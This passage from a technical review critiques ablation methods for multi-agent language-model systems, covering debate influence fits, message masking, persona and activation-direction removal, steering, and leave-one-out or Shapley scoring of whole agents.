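independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, five answers are worth about 1.7. Removing a message that repeats another may therefore cost almost nothing.

### Estimating influence without removing anything

Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, estimated how strongly agents influence each other without any ablation. Five agents answered multiple-choice questions over five rounds, and each agent reported a probability for every option. The researchers then fitted a formula that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to describe how people's opinions change in groups:

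bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢ sᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) αᵢ bᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t)

bᵢ(t) is agent i's belief in round t, and sᵢ is its opening belief. The agent's stubbornness γᵢ is the weight given to its opening belief. A share αᵢ of the remaining weight goes to its current belief, and the rest goes to its peers' beliefs. wᵢⱼ is the fraction of the peers' share that goes to agent j.

If an agent started at 80% for Raise and is now at 60%, and its peers' weighted average is 30%, then with γ = 0.5 and α = 0.4 its next belief is 0.5 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 30, or 61%.

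The formula fitted well, with a mean squared error of about 0.002, or a typical error of around 4 percentage points in the probability of an option. The weights varied a lot between questions. Most debates ended in agreement. Agents that were confident at the start, especially compared with the others, tended to have the most influence. Bause and colleagues conclude that debate works like a weighted average of the opening beliefs, with weights that depend on the question. Debate can beat a fixed average if it gives more weight to agents whose opening beliefs are correct.

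Their accuracy figures give some support for debate. Across 36 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt style, debate was more accurate than averaging the opening beliefs in 26, equal in 2 and less accurate in 8. It was more accurate in all 12 combinations on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, by an average of 2 points, but in only 5 of 12 on CommonsenseQA. The researchers also compared debate with a stronger baseline, a fixed set of weights chosen using the correct answers to give the best accuracy on the same questions. Debate was more accurate than this baseline in 17 combinations, equal in 4 and less accurate in 15.

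The good fit is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because the researchers fitted it to each question separately. With five agents, the formula has 25 free parameters. A question with three options provides at most 50 independent numbers to fit, and many of these hardly change once the agents agree.

A large weight wᵢⱼ does not prove that agent j's messages changed agent i's mind, because agent i might have moved to the same answer by reconsidering alone. If two peers always give similar answers, the fit cannot identify which of them had the influence. Bause and colleagues report that stubborn agents are the most influential, but this follows partly from how they define influence. They define it as the weight an agent's opening belief would have in the final outcome if the debate went on forever. In the formula, that weight is proportional to the agent's stubbornness, so an agent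 with no stubbornness has no influence, however persuasive it is.

The formula also can't describe a debate in which agents discover something new. It only averages their opening beliefs, so if every agent starts with less than 10% for Lower, the prediction for Lower always stays below 10%. Agents who combine their separate clues might end up at 10% or higher.

Fitting is still useful because it needs no extra runs and can show which messages are worth removing. An experimenter could set agent A's weights to zero in the fitted formula, predict how the others would vote, and then withhold A's messages to see whether the prediction holds. Without that last step, the weights only describe how the agents' beliefs changed together.

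### Masking one kind of content

In *What Do Agents Communicate?* (May 2026), Chun and Ahmed removed particular kinds of content from agents' messages. They sorted the sentences into five categories: the answer, reasoning, verification, references to another agent's work, and statements that an answer is unchanged. GPT-4o did most of the labelling and agreed with human annotators 92% of the time. Chun and Ahmed then replaced every passage in one category with a mask marker before the next agent read the message.

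They tested five systems of three agents each on two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, one general and one specialised in code. The 4,133 cases came from six benchmarks covering maths, general questions and code. With one condition for each category and one control, this made 247,980 masked runs. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy from masking on maths problems with the general model.

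| System | Answers masked | Reasoning masked |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of three identical agents | +17.7 | +18.1 |
| Planner, solver and reviewer | +10.6 | −18.6 |
| Proposer, critic and judge | −0.1 | −1.8 |
| Group discussion until a majority agrees | +7.7 | −1.3 |
| Group discussion, then a vote | +6.2 | −1.7 |
| Average | +8.4 | −1.1 |

Chun and Ahmed conclude that removing reasoning consistently harms performance. Their figures support this only for the setup with a planner, solver and reviewer, where the plan probably counts as reasoning, so masking it leaves the solver with almost nothing to follow. In the two group discussions, masking the reasoning lowered accuracy by under 2 points with the general model and raised it by 8.5 and 5.7 points with the code model. These results are weak evidence for the theory that agents persuade each other with good arguments, at least on these problems.

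The large gains from masking in the chain of identical agents also need careful interpretation. Without masking, the chain's accuracy was only 35%, far below that of the other systems. Masking may have helped by interrupting whatever was going badly wrong in the chain.

Masking a category does not always remove its information. In an example from the study, the mask covers "Answer: $90", but the next agent can still read that $30 × 3 = $90. In the system with a judge, the judge received the unmasked messages, so masking keeps the proposer and the critic from reading the masked content in each other's messages, but both can still influence the judge directly.

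The largest effects involve rare categories and are hard to believe. In the chain of identical agents working on code, statements that an answer was unchanged appeared in 0.86% of the code model's messages. Masking them reportedly raised accuracy from 34.9% to 100%. Each case has nine messages, so at most 8% of cases contained anything to mask, and masking could not have affected the rest. The researchers may have scored some conditions only on cases where the category appeared and compared them with a baseline from all cases.

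Other rare categories help gauge the noise. In some conditions the category almost never appeared, yet accuracy still changed by up to 0.8 points, so differences of that size mean little here.

Chun and Ahmed included a control that masked a random passage, which changed accuracy by about a point at most. This shows that a mask marker alone does little harm. But the results contain only one control for all five categories, and it cannot match the length of both the answer passages, which averaged about 25 characters, and the reasoning passages, which averaged between 551 and 917.

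They also required agents to include reasoning, verification and references, and reported recovering up to 86% of failed cases. The unmasked system had already solved the cases behind that figure, so much of the recovery may undo the masking. Among cases that failed both with and without masking, the recovery rate was between 1% and 62%. Rerunning these cases without the new instructions would also have solved some, but the study did not include that comparison.

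### Giving every version the same computation

Masking also changed how much the agents wrote and read. With the code model, removing the reasoning cut average tokens per maths problem from about 3,900 to 1,800. A change in accuracy could therefore come from the missing content or from the reduced computation.

Comparisons between debate and voting have the same problem. A debate with five agents and two rounds after the opening needs 15 model calls, while a vote on the opening answers needs five. The extra calls make debate look worse if it loses, as it did on average for Choi and colleagues, but if it wins, a vote among 15 agents might have done equally well. This objection applies to the 26 wins that Bause and colleagues found for debate, because the debates used several times as many answers as the average they beat. Bause and colleagues themselves cite a 2026 study by Tran and Kiela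 in which single agents outperformed groups on multi-step questions when both had the same budget of thinking tokens.

Comparing systems with equal numbers of calls may still be unfair, since debaters have more to read. If five agents each write 300 words per round and read everyone's answers, together they write 1,500 words and read 7,500. Ten agents write 3,000 and read 30,000, so doubling the group quadruples the reading. An experimenter can match calls, tokens written, total tokens or money spent, and should state which. Matching money is usually best for a developer, but matching the number of attempts at the problem matters more for a claim about what agents learn from each other.

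No single control accounts for everything that a debate adds:

| Alternative to the full debate | What the full debate adds |
|---|---|
| A vote among more agents, at the same cost | Any chance to revise |
| Each agent revises alone for the same number of rounds | Anything from other agents |
| Agents see each other's answers without the reasons | The reasons |
| Agents see full answers from other agents that never read theirs | Replies to what an agent wrote |

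Revising alone is the most neglected of these. The Federal Reserve study, for example, had no such condition.

Debate also spends computation on cases where it can do little because all five opening answers already agree. In the system that Yoa and colleagues designed, one agent answers alone and consults another only when the probabilities of its own words indicate uncertainty. They report accuracy comparable to that of multi-agent systems, using about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent. An experimenter testing debate can likewise report results separately for cases with split opening votes. If only a fifth of cases have split votes and debate improves accuracy only on those, by 10 points, the average over all cases rises by 2 points.

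## Removing an agent's stance

Researchers call an agent's leaning its "stance", "belief" or "persona", but they use these terms for three different things, and removing each takes a different experiment.

| What "stance" refers to | How to remove it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A persona written in the prompt | Delete or replace the text | The model's default leaning |
| A variable in a statistical model of the agent | Refit the statistical model without it | The agent itself, unchanged |
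| A direction in the network's internal activity | Subtract it while the network runs | The prompt, and other routes through the network |

A persona is easy to delete because it is only text. A statistical variable, such as the stubbornness in the opinion formula, is part of the analyst's description of the agent. The analyst can refit the description without the variable and see how much worse it predicts the votes. The agents aren't run again, so the result shows whether the variable is useful for describing them, but doesn't show whether anything inside them corresponds to it. To remove an internal direction, the experimenter has to intervene in the network's calculations, which requires access to the model's internals.

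A system can give an agent its stance in more than one way. *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (2026) gives each simulated survey respondent a written profile and also adds identity vectors to the network's internal activity, so deleting the profile would leave the vectors in place.

### The default leaning

An agent without a persona still has the tendencies its model learned in training. In Takano and colleagues' experiment, agents without stance sentences chose Hold about as often (67% of votes) as agents with a "neutral" stance did before debate (65%). Both groups chose Raise more often than Lower. Removing the stances therefore produced something close to a committee of seven neutral agents.

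This default can hide the effect of an instruction. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) had the small model Qwen2.5-7B play six economic games. Its answers were about as selfish without instructions as when the prompt encouraged self-interest. An experimenter who deleted "act selfishly" might conclude that the model ignores such instructions, when it acts selfishly without them.

Defaults also differ between models, and instructions do not remove the differences. In the moral debates of *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a prompt that gave consensus the same weight as correctness made all models change their verdicts more often. GPT still changed its verdict much less often than Claude and Gemini did.

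An experimenter should therefore replace stances as well as delete them. Giving the hawk the dove's sentence shows how much the text can change that agent's output. To find out whether a committee benefits from disagreement, the experimenter can give all seven agents the same stance, repeat this for each stance, and compare the results with the mixed committee's.

In Takano and colleagues' debates, deleting the hawk's stance from its own instructions may not be enough to remove it, because later prompts still tell every agent which one is the hawk. An agent's previous answer can also preserve its position. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) studied debates among three copies of a small model. They swapped the labels on two messages, so that an agent read a peer's answer as its own earlier one. This multiplied the odds of choosing that answer by 2.1 to 3.7, depending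 on the model.

### A lemma that holds for any variable

Takano and colleagues also give the stance a mathematical role, which they adapted from *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024). *Multi-LLM Debate* uses θ for the concept behind a question, much like the idea behind an answer in Hu and colleagues' theory. Takano and colleagues use θ for a policy leaning instead.

Their first lemma splits the probability of an answer z by stance. As before, x is the text, v the figures, Z the previous round's answers and φ the model's fixed parameters:

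P(z | x, v, Z, φ) = Σ P(z | θ, x, v, Z, φ) × P(θ | x, v, Z, φ)

The sum runs over all stances. Suppose that, given the evidence, an agent is hawkish with probability 0.7 and dovish with probability 0.3. If it chooses Raise with probability 0.8 when hawkish and 0.2 when dovish, the overall probability of Raise is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.62.

This is the law of total probability, and it holds for any variable. If θ is the result of an unrelated coin toss, the agent chooses Raise with probability 0.62 after heads and 0.62 after tails, and the weighted sum is still 0.62. Estornell and Liu note that their version holds for any choice of concepts (their printed equation has a product sign where the sum belongs). The lemma therefore can't be evidence that agents have stances, or that stances affect what they do.

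The second lemma requires a real assumption:

P(z | θ, x, v, Z, φ) = P(z | θ, φ)

Anything the agent reads, including the text, the figures and its peers' answers, can affect its answer only by changing its stance.

Estornell and Liu justify this by comparing θ, together with the model's parameters, to the internal summary that some networks make of their input and then use in place of it. The assumption is plausible for a summary made of thousands of numbers, which can record whether inflation is 3% or 8%. It is a much stronger assumption in the Federal Reserve study, which uses five labels, such as "moderately dovish", that can't record this difference.

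### Fix the stance and change the text

The assumption can be tested directly if θ is the stance in the prompt. An experimenter could give an agent the strong hawk's sentence and business reports from a boom, run its opening round 100 times, then run it 100 more times with reports from a recession and everything else unchanged. Under the assumption, the share of Raise answers should differ only by chance. If it falls from 80% to 30%, for example, the text affects the answer in a way that the assigned stance does not capture. Keeping the text fixed and changing the peers' answers would test the part of the assumption about Z.

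Takano and colleagues did not run this test, but their results contradict the assumption for assigned stances. Their committee had the same seven stances at all 60 meetings, and it predicted the real decisions better than chance. If each answer depended only on the stance, the committee would have had the same chance of deciding Raise before every meeting, and its predictions could have matched the real decisions only by luck.

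A defender could argue that the sentence in the prompt is φ, not θ, as the study's notation key indicates, but then none of the study's ablations removes θ. The true stance, θ, would stay hidden and could change with the evidence, so an agent prompted to be hawkish might become dovish in a recession.

The reply also makes the assumption too easy to satisfy. If θ can be anything, it can be the answer the agent is about to give. Knowing θ then makes the text, figures and peers irrelevant, as the assumption requires, but explains nothing. To make the assumption testable, an experimenter has to measure the stance separately. For example, the experimenter could show each agent the evidence, ask whether inflation or unemployment is the greater concern, and then check whether the text still affects votes among agents that gave the same answer.

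### Counting one text eight times

The second lemma also describes how an agent arrives at its stance:

P(θ | x, v, Z, φ) ∝ P(x, v | θ, φ) × P(θ | φ) × P(z₁ | θ, φ) × … × P(zₙ | θ, φ)

The proof also assumes that, given θ, the peers' answers are independent of the text and figures and of each other. The lemma states neither assumption, and neither is realistic for agents that have all read the same text.

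Suppose the hawkish and dovish stances start out equally likely, and the text is twice as likely under the hawkish one, so the odds become 2 to 1 in favor of hawkish. Seven agents then read this text and answer Raise because of it, and each Raise is also twice as likely under the hawkish stance. The formula multiplies the odds by 2 once for the text and seven times for the answers, which gives 256 to 1. If the answers reflect nothing but the text, the odds should stay at 2 to 1.

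The correct formula would use the probability of the peers' answers given both the stance and the text. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, since each draws its words at random and may notice something the others missed. Batra and colleagues estimated how much independence remains on questions where their three agents initially disagreed. After twelve rounds, the three were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10 independent voters, depending on the model, when they reconsidered alone, and to 1.02 to 1.07 when they debated.

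In Estornell and Liu's theory, every message is evidence about the single concept behind the question. This is another problem for the adaptation, because when θ is an agent's own leaning, it is hard to see why a dove's vote should be evidence of whether the agent receiving it is a hawk.

The formula might describe how language models behave, even if it is a bad way to reason. Estornell and Liu prove that, in their version of it, enough similar answers outweigh the question itself, and they report seeing this in practice. An experimenter could test this by showing an agent the same argument from one, three and six peers. If each copy multiplies the odds by the same amount, the agent is treating repetitions as new evidence.

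### Removing parts of a profile

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, removed personas one part at a time. Groups of agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each agent reading the discussion so far, and then the first agent wrote the final answer. A language model had generated each agent's persona, which consisted of a personality (friendly, sceptical, neutral or aggressive), an area of expertise, and three to five beliefs about how to solve problems, such as "Precision outweighs speed". Unlike a hawk's stance, these beliefs don't favour a particular answer.

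The table shows accuracy with the full profile minus accuracy without the named part, in percentage points. A positive number means the part helped.

| Subject | Llama: beliefs | Llama: personality | Llama: expertise | Qwen: beliefs | Qwen: personality | Qwen: expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract algebra | +9.3 | +10.8 | +12.5 | −13.7 | +1.0 | −4.2 |
| Computer science | +2.6 | +18.8 | +4.8 | −5.2 | −1.2 | +0.4 |
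| Physics | +7.8 | +16.6 | +4.2 | −10.3 | −1.0 | −4.7 |
| Formal logic | +0.5 | +8.8 | −2.8 | −6.4 | +1.5 | −3.9 |
| Global facts | +3.4 | +11.3 | +8.4 | +2.0 | +4.4 | +1.7 |
| Philosophy | −21.6 | +15.2 | −10.1 | −23.8 | +1.2 | −11.9 |

Personality helped Llama in every subject, by 13.6 points on average, but hardly affected Qwen. Beliefs lowered Qwen's accuracy in five of six subjects, and in philosophy they lowered both models' accuracy by more than 20 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the beliefs made disagreements worse, but did not test this.

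The paper's discussion of the results reverses several signs. For instance, it describes removing beliefs as harmful in philosophy and helpful to Llama in physics, but the table shows the opposite. It also refers to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, whereas the methods section says that the ablation used the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The size matters because, in the same study, small models got worse as the group grew.

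The experiment used only 17 questions per subject, each repeated three times, so one question is worth 5.9 points. Of the 36 effects, 19 are smaller than that. The large losses in philosophy correspond to about four questions.

The parts of a profile may also overlap. An agent that loses its sceptical personality might still have a belief about checking every step. Li and colleagues also ran agents without any of the three parts, which could reveal such overlap, but they left this condition out of their table. The instructions for generating profiles required the last agent in each group to be aggressive, so some of Llama's gain from personality may come from having one aggressive agent.

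Other studies suggest that personas can affect the conversation more than the outcome. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), instructions about tone changed how much agreement the agents expressed, but the agents switched options in only about 5% of turns. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) reports that removing diverse personas from a debate system lowered performance, but by less than removing the trained modules that control how the agents interact.

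*Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts* (Bo, Hu and Liu, 2026) measured changes in the conversation itself when three agents, for example a farmer, a conservationist and a community representative, discussed land use for ten rounds. Deleting the text that described an agent's task and persona made rebuttals rarer and stances less consistent. The drop in consistency is partly an artifact of the score, which measures how similar an agent's words are to the persona text, so agents that have read the text can score well by repeating it. The drop in rebuttals is better evidence because a separate model judged them without using the persona. The deletion also removed the task description, so the persona may not be responsible for the whole effect.

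### Retraining an agent without its belief

*LAMB*, by Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), reports a belief ablation with the agent retrained for each condition. Its single agent looks for objects in a simulated house and uses them to complete tasks. The agent's "belief" is a memory of its surroundings, not a leaning. This memory consists of twelve learned vectors placed before the prompt. Four summarise what the agent has observed, and eight hold competing guesses, for example that the laptop is on the bed or that it is in a drawer.

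| Version | Tasks completed within 50 actions |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 95.5% |
| Without the summary of observations | 93.5% |
| Without the competing guesses | 90.5% |
| Without any belief input | 82.0% |
| Twelve vectors without this structure | 51.5% |

Removing the belief input lowered the score by 13.5 points, or 27 of the 200 tasks. The drops from removing the summary and the guesses separately add up to only 7.0 points, so each may partly compensate when the other is missing.

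An agent retrained without the belief can learn to make better use of its remaining inputs, which here are the goal, the current observation, the available actions and the last action. The 13.5 points therefore measure what the belief adds beyond what the agent can learn to do without it. Deleting the belief vectors from the finished agent would measure how much that agent relies on them, and the loss would probably be larger because the agent was never trained without them.

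A developer deciding whether to build such a memory should retrain the agent without it, while an auditor of an existing agent should remove the memory at run time. In committees that run on prompts, the designer can approximate retraining with less compute by deleting the stances and then improving the rest of the prompt before comparing the two systems.

Retraining also introduces chance, because two training runs with the same design can produce agents of different quality. Ding and colleagues report one result per version, so the 2-point loss from removing the summary, a difference of only four tasks, could easily be noise. The version with unstructured vectors scored 44 points below the full agent, but it also did much worse than the version with no belief, so most of the 44 points is harm done by the vectors.

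### Erasing and steering a direction

Each layer of a language model represents every word fragment in a prompt as a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that separates, say, altruistic from selfish answers. Sun and Zhang had Qwen answer 50 moral dilemmas, each with five prompts that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest. They averaged the activations for each kind of answer at layer 20 of 28. The difference between the two averages is the altruism direction.

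To erase a direction, an experimenter removes the part of the activations that lies along it. If a is the list of activations and u is the direction, scaled to length 1, the erased version is

a′ = a − (a · u) u

If there are only two activations, (3, 4), and the direction lies along the first, removing that direction gives (0, 4). But zero may not be a neutral value. If the first activation normally lies between 2 and 6, its average is a better replacement, for the same reason that zero is a bad substitute for a missing inflation figure.

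Steering instead adds a multiple of the direction:

a′ = a + βu

Sun and Zhang steered the model in a game where it receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. Without steering, it gave $15 on average. With β = 3 (applied to a direction not scaled to length 1), it gave $55. Steering the other way made it only slightly more selfish, and beyond β = −2 its gifts grew again. They suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism in the model's activations. Subtracting a hawkish direction therefore can't be relied on to make an agent dovish, or even neutral.

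Steering can also change what a model writes without changing its decisions to match. In a game about making amends, steering towards altruism tripled the altruism ratings of the model's answers but raised its payments by only half. Steering towards forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving after a betrayal but send the other player less money. An ablation that scores only transcripts would not detect this mismatch.

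Strong steering also damages the model. Its reasons stopped matching its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Adding a random direction of the same length is a useful control because it shows how much of a change comes from merely disturbing the network.

The main advantage of steering over prompting is finer control. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), telling an agent to be "barely risky" had no effect, while telling it to be "slightly risky" made it gamble for very small rewards. Steering changed its choices more gradually.

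### A stance that is readable but unused

Finding a direction in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Batra and colleagues told an agent that a disagreeing peer was either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, and that the peer's record on similar questions was strong, poor or unknown. Given one case with a professor and one with a member of the public, a simple classifier reading the activations of Qwen3.5-9B picked out the professor 85% of the time. Yet calling the peer a professor multiplied the odds of the agent adopting the peer's answer by only 1.08, while a strong record instead of a poor one multiplied them by 1.75.

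The researchers then copied activations from a run with one description into a run with the other, and scaled the two kinds of change to the same size. The record still had about four times the effect of the status. Status mattered much more in another model, Gemma-4-E4B, so the Qwen result may not generalize.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar gap within one network, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A classifier could predict fairly well from the activations at layer 24 whether the model was about to agree, but steering at that layer had almost no effect. Steering had the largest effect at layer 8. The signal at layer 24 may only reflect an outcome that earlier layers have already determined.

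### When the rest of the network compensates

The opposite mistake is also possible. A network may use a stance even though erasing it changes nothing, because the same information can travel by another route.

Batra and colleagues found such a route for peer messages. Models usually look back at earlier words through a mechanism called attention, which an experimenter can block. Blocking it removed all of the peers' measured influence in a version of Llama that relies on attention throughout, but left about a fifth of that influence in Qwen3.5-9B. Only 8 of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 layers use full attention. The other 24 carry a running summary of the text that the block does not reach.

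That route exists before the experimenter removes anything. In other cases, a part of the network contributes more after the removal, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. One simple cause is that many networks rescale the activations before each layer to keep their overall size steady. For example, scaling the activations (3, 4) to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If the first number is erased before scaling, (0, 4) becomes (0, 1), so the second number is 1 instead of 0.8 even though it carries no new information.

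An experimenter can measure how much later layers compensate for an erased stance by erasing it in two separate runs. In the first, the later layers respond freely. In the second, the experimenter holds their contributions at the values from the intact network. If the answer changes much more in the second run, the later layers were compensating in the first.

### Steering agents in a group

Researchers have started to steer agents that interact, mostly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses every round whether to cooperate or defect. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, strengthened an internal feature linked to good-faith negotiation, which lowered the average defection rate by 28 percentage points. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025)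 also reports more cooperation after steering agents' personalities, but only for one set of payoffs.

Batra and colleagues studied a setting closer to a debating committee. They intervened inside agents that had just read their peers' answers, but they changed how an agent processed messages and descriptions of its peers rather than the agent's own stance. They measured one agent's next answer and did not continue the debate to a group decision.

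An experiment on stances could erase the hawkish direction in one agent for the whole debate, then in all seven. When it is erased in only one agent, the other six can still make hawkish arguments, and that agent may repeat them. If the committee's decisions change only when the direction is erased in all seven, they depend on the group's hawkish leaning but not on any single agent's.

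## Removing or replacing a whole agent

Besides a stance, an agent may give a committee information that no other agent has, or do a job that the rest of the system waits for. If an experimenter removes an agent with such a job, they have to decide what will do that job instead, and the measured effect depends on this decision.

### Who takes over the job?

Montazeri and colleagues removed one specialist agent at a time from PublicAgent, a system that answers questions about public datasets, and left its work to the orchestrator. A separate model then chose between the full system's report and the reduced system's, without knowing which was which. This comparison measures how well the specialist does the job relative to the orchestrator, and sometimes the specialist does it worse. With GPT-4o mini, the full system won only 42% of the comparisons on factual consistency against the version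 without the analysis agent, counting ties as half a win. Montazeri and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mini depends on this agent to get its facts right, but a win rate below 50% suggests that the agent made factual consistency worse.

The orchestrator could not always make up for a missing agent. Without the agent that finds the data or the one that analyses it, the system often produced no meaningful output, while removing either of the other two mostly made the reports worse. The study gives no results for removing the report writer with Grok 3 Mini, which the researchers attribute to the model's difficulty in producing a report without it. Leaving failed runs out of the average makes the most essential agents look less important than they are, so it is safer to report the share of failed runs separately.

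In *Towards Reliable Fetal Ultrasound Interpretation with Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced agents with simpler substitutes. Their system answers multiple-choice questions about fetal ultrasound images. Expert agents run measurement and classification tools, five voters judge the image, and an arbiter weighs all the evidence and picks an answer. When the researchers removed the arbiter, a majority vote of the five voters decided the answer. When they removed the expert agents, a single tool did the agents' work. The table shows accuracy (%).

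| Question | Full system | Vote instead of arbiter | One tool instead of expert agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of the head during labour | 71.9 | 67.2 | 40.6 |
| Part of the body in the image | 93.1 | 82.8 | 88.8 |
| Head circumference | 100.0 | 74.7 | 100.0 |

The expert agents seem to add nothing to the measurement of head circumference, but this result shows only that one tool was enough for the task. The arbiter's 25 points on the same task are also hard to interpret because, according to the paper's description, the voters do not receive the tools' measurements, so replacing the arbiter with a vote removes those measurements too. Some of the information may have reached the voters anyway, since the same model working alone got only 39% right. Giving the tools a vote would have tested the arbiter's judgment better.

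### Three choices behind every score

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) present a general framework for this problem in *Agents that Matter*. They argue that an agent's score is meaningful only after the experimenter chooses a target metric, a reference state to stand in for the agent, and a weighting of the combinations in which to test it. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value are two such weightings.

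They compare four interventions, which suit different decisions:

| Intervention | What happens to the agent | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|
| Real removal | The system runs without it | Whether to drop the agent |
| Imagined removal | A model reads the transcript and judges whether the task would have succeeded without it | The same, at lower cost |
| Model replacement | It keeps its role but runs on another model | Which model to pay for |
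| Optimised prompt | It keeps its role and model but gets a prompt that a program has improved | Whose prompt to change |

The researchers tested all four on teams of four or five specialists running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The tasks came from four benchmarks:

- PlanCraft asks agents to craft items in a game modelled on Minecraft.
- WorkBench consists of office tasks that involve calendars, email and customer records.
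- BrowseComp-Plus poses research questions about a fixed collection of 100,000 documents.
- LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests.

On each benchmark, the agents worked independently, as peers who shared their findings, under an orchestrator, or under an orchestrator while also messaging each other.

Each benchmark supplied 100 tasks for scoring the agents, 100 for improving their prompts, and another 200 for checking whether acting on the scores helped. Separate tasks are useful for this check because an agent may look dispensable on the first 100 by luck, in which case removing it will probably hurt performance on the other 200.

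### One agent, several scores

In this study, a negative score means the intervention lowered the success rate, so the signs are the reverse of those in the leave-one-out formula. The scores in the next two paragraphs are Shapley values.

In the programming team, only one agent, the coder, can edit the program. Removing it lowered success by 62 points when the agents worked independently and by 64 when they worked as peers, while improving its prompt raised success by only 2 to 3 points. Removing the orchestrator lowered success by between 16 and 34 points on every benchmark, but switching it from GPT-5.4 to GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, changed success by between −4 and +3 points.

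Across the 80 pairings of an agent with a communication structure, actually removing the agent lowered success in 91%. Replacing the model raised success in 46% of pairings, and optimising the prompt raised it in 61%.

*Agent That Matters*, an earlier study from the same project, reports a similar dependence in MetaGPT, a system that imitates a software company. The product manager was a veto player, which in game theory means a member without whom no combination succeeds. The quality assurance engineer contributed almost nothing or did harm. If later agents can't start until they receive the product manager's requirements, removing it stops the work however good or bad those requirements are, so being a veto player doesn't prove skill. Replacing the product manager with a weaker model or a fixed template would show how much its judgment matters.

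Although a high share of removals were harmful, Lu and colleagues got more encouraging results on new tasks when they removed the agent that leave-one-out tests had identified as the best to remove. Success stayed the same or improved in 12 of 16 settings, and token use fell by up to 33%. On WorkBench, success rose by 3.5 points on average, with 26.5% fewer tokens. These results are compatible with the Shapley values, which also count each agent's contribution to small teams, where almost every agent is needed. For a developer who wants to shrink an existing team by one agent, the leave-one-out effect is the appropriate measure.

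The effect of replacing an agent's model depends on the substitute. On WorkBench, switching up to three agents to GPT-OSS-120B raised success by 1.5 to 6.5 points but increased total token use by 19% to 73%. An earlier version of the study, which used other models, reported token savings of up to 35%. On PlanCraft, testing every combination took 3.7 times as many tokens with replacement as with removal, but cost only 29% more.

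The researchers also tried five smaller models as substitutes in a PlanCraft team that ran on a Gemini model. Three Qwen models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters did about equally well. Agents running on the 3-billion-parameter Llama took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with one of these had much the same effect as removing it.

The substitute can also be a stronger model. In *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) upgraded the models used for planning, reasoning, action and reflection in all 16 combinations. Their Shapley values indicate which of the four jobs benefits most from the stronger model, but are of little use for predicting what would happen if that job were removed.

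### Asking a model to imagine the removal

Real removal is expensive. On PlanCraft, one run of the leave-one-out tests cost $213 and one run of every combination cost $705. With imagined removal, computing the same scores cost $3 and $27, respectively.

In *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) run a normal debate, then instruct every agent but one to "rethink this question by disregarding the response from" that one. They use the new answers to approximate a debate without that agent.

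Let N be the number of agents and T the number of rounds. The question has Q tokens, each answer R tokens and the extra instruction C tokens. By the researchers' formulas, the two methods use

new debate: (N − 1)(Q + R(N − 2)(T − 1) + RT)

imagined removal: (N − 1)(C + R)

With five agents, three rounds, Q = 200, R = 300 and C = 30, a new debate takes 11,600 tokens and imagined removal takes 1,320, a saving of 89%. These formulas count each message once per reader. If the program resends the whole conversation every round, as chat programs commonly do, the totals rise to 20,400 and 15,320, and the saving falls to 25%. In the MetaGPT study, imagined removal increased token use.

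Cui and colleagues tested the method with agents running on GPT-3.5 and one weaker agent on Baichuan2-7B. The table shows the committee's accuracy (%) in three-agent debates when they removed one of the two stronger agents.

| Task | Full debate | Real removal | Imagined removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 76.1 | 75.7 | 81.1 |
| General knowledge exam | 66.7 | 56.8 | 52.7 |
| Writing biographies | 59.5 | 46.8 | 55.9 |

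On the maths problems, real removal hardly changed accuracy, while imagined removal raised it by 5 points, to 81.1%. Accuracy was the same when the researchers told the agents to ignore the weak agent instead. The improvement may therefore come from having another chance to think, whichever agent the instruction names. Asking the agents to rethink without ignoring anyone would test this, but Cui and colleagues compared their method only with the full debate and real removal.

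Imagined removal did better at predicting the direction of change. It moved the committee's accuracy in the same direction as real removal in 14 of 18 comparisons, which covered three tasks, three team sizes and the removal of either a strong agent or the weak one.

Lu and colleagues used an outside judge in place of the debaters. The judge reads the full team's transcript, with each agent marked as present or removed, and predicts success or failure. On PlanCraft, the judges disagreed with the real runs in 30% to 52% of cases, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

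The judges mostly overestimated success. In PlanCraft teams with an orchestrator, the true average success rate over all combinations was between 11% and 15%, and more elaborate judging methods overestimated it by 43 to 47 percentage points. One likely reason is that the transcript comes from the full team, so the remaining agents' messages already contain what they learned from the agent the judge is supposed to ignore. Deleted information can return in the same way in a debate.

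The programming results fit this explanation. The judges correctly gave teams without a coder almost no chance of success when the agents worked independently. They gave such teams much higher chances when the agents communicated, although these teams still could not write a program.

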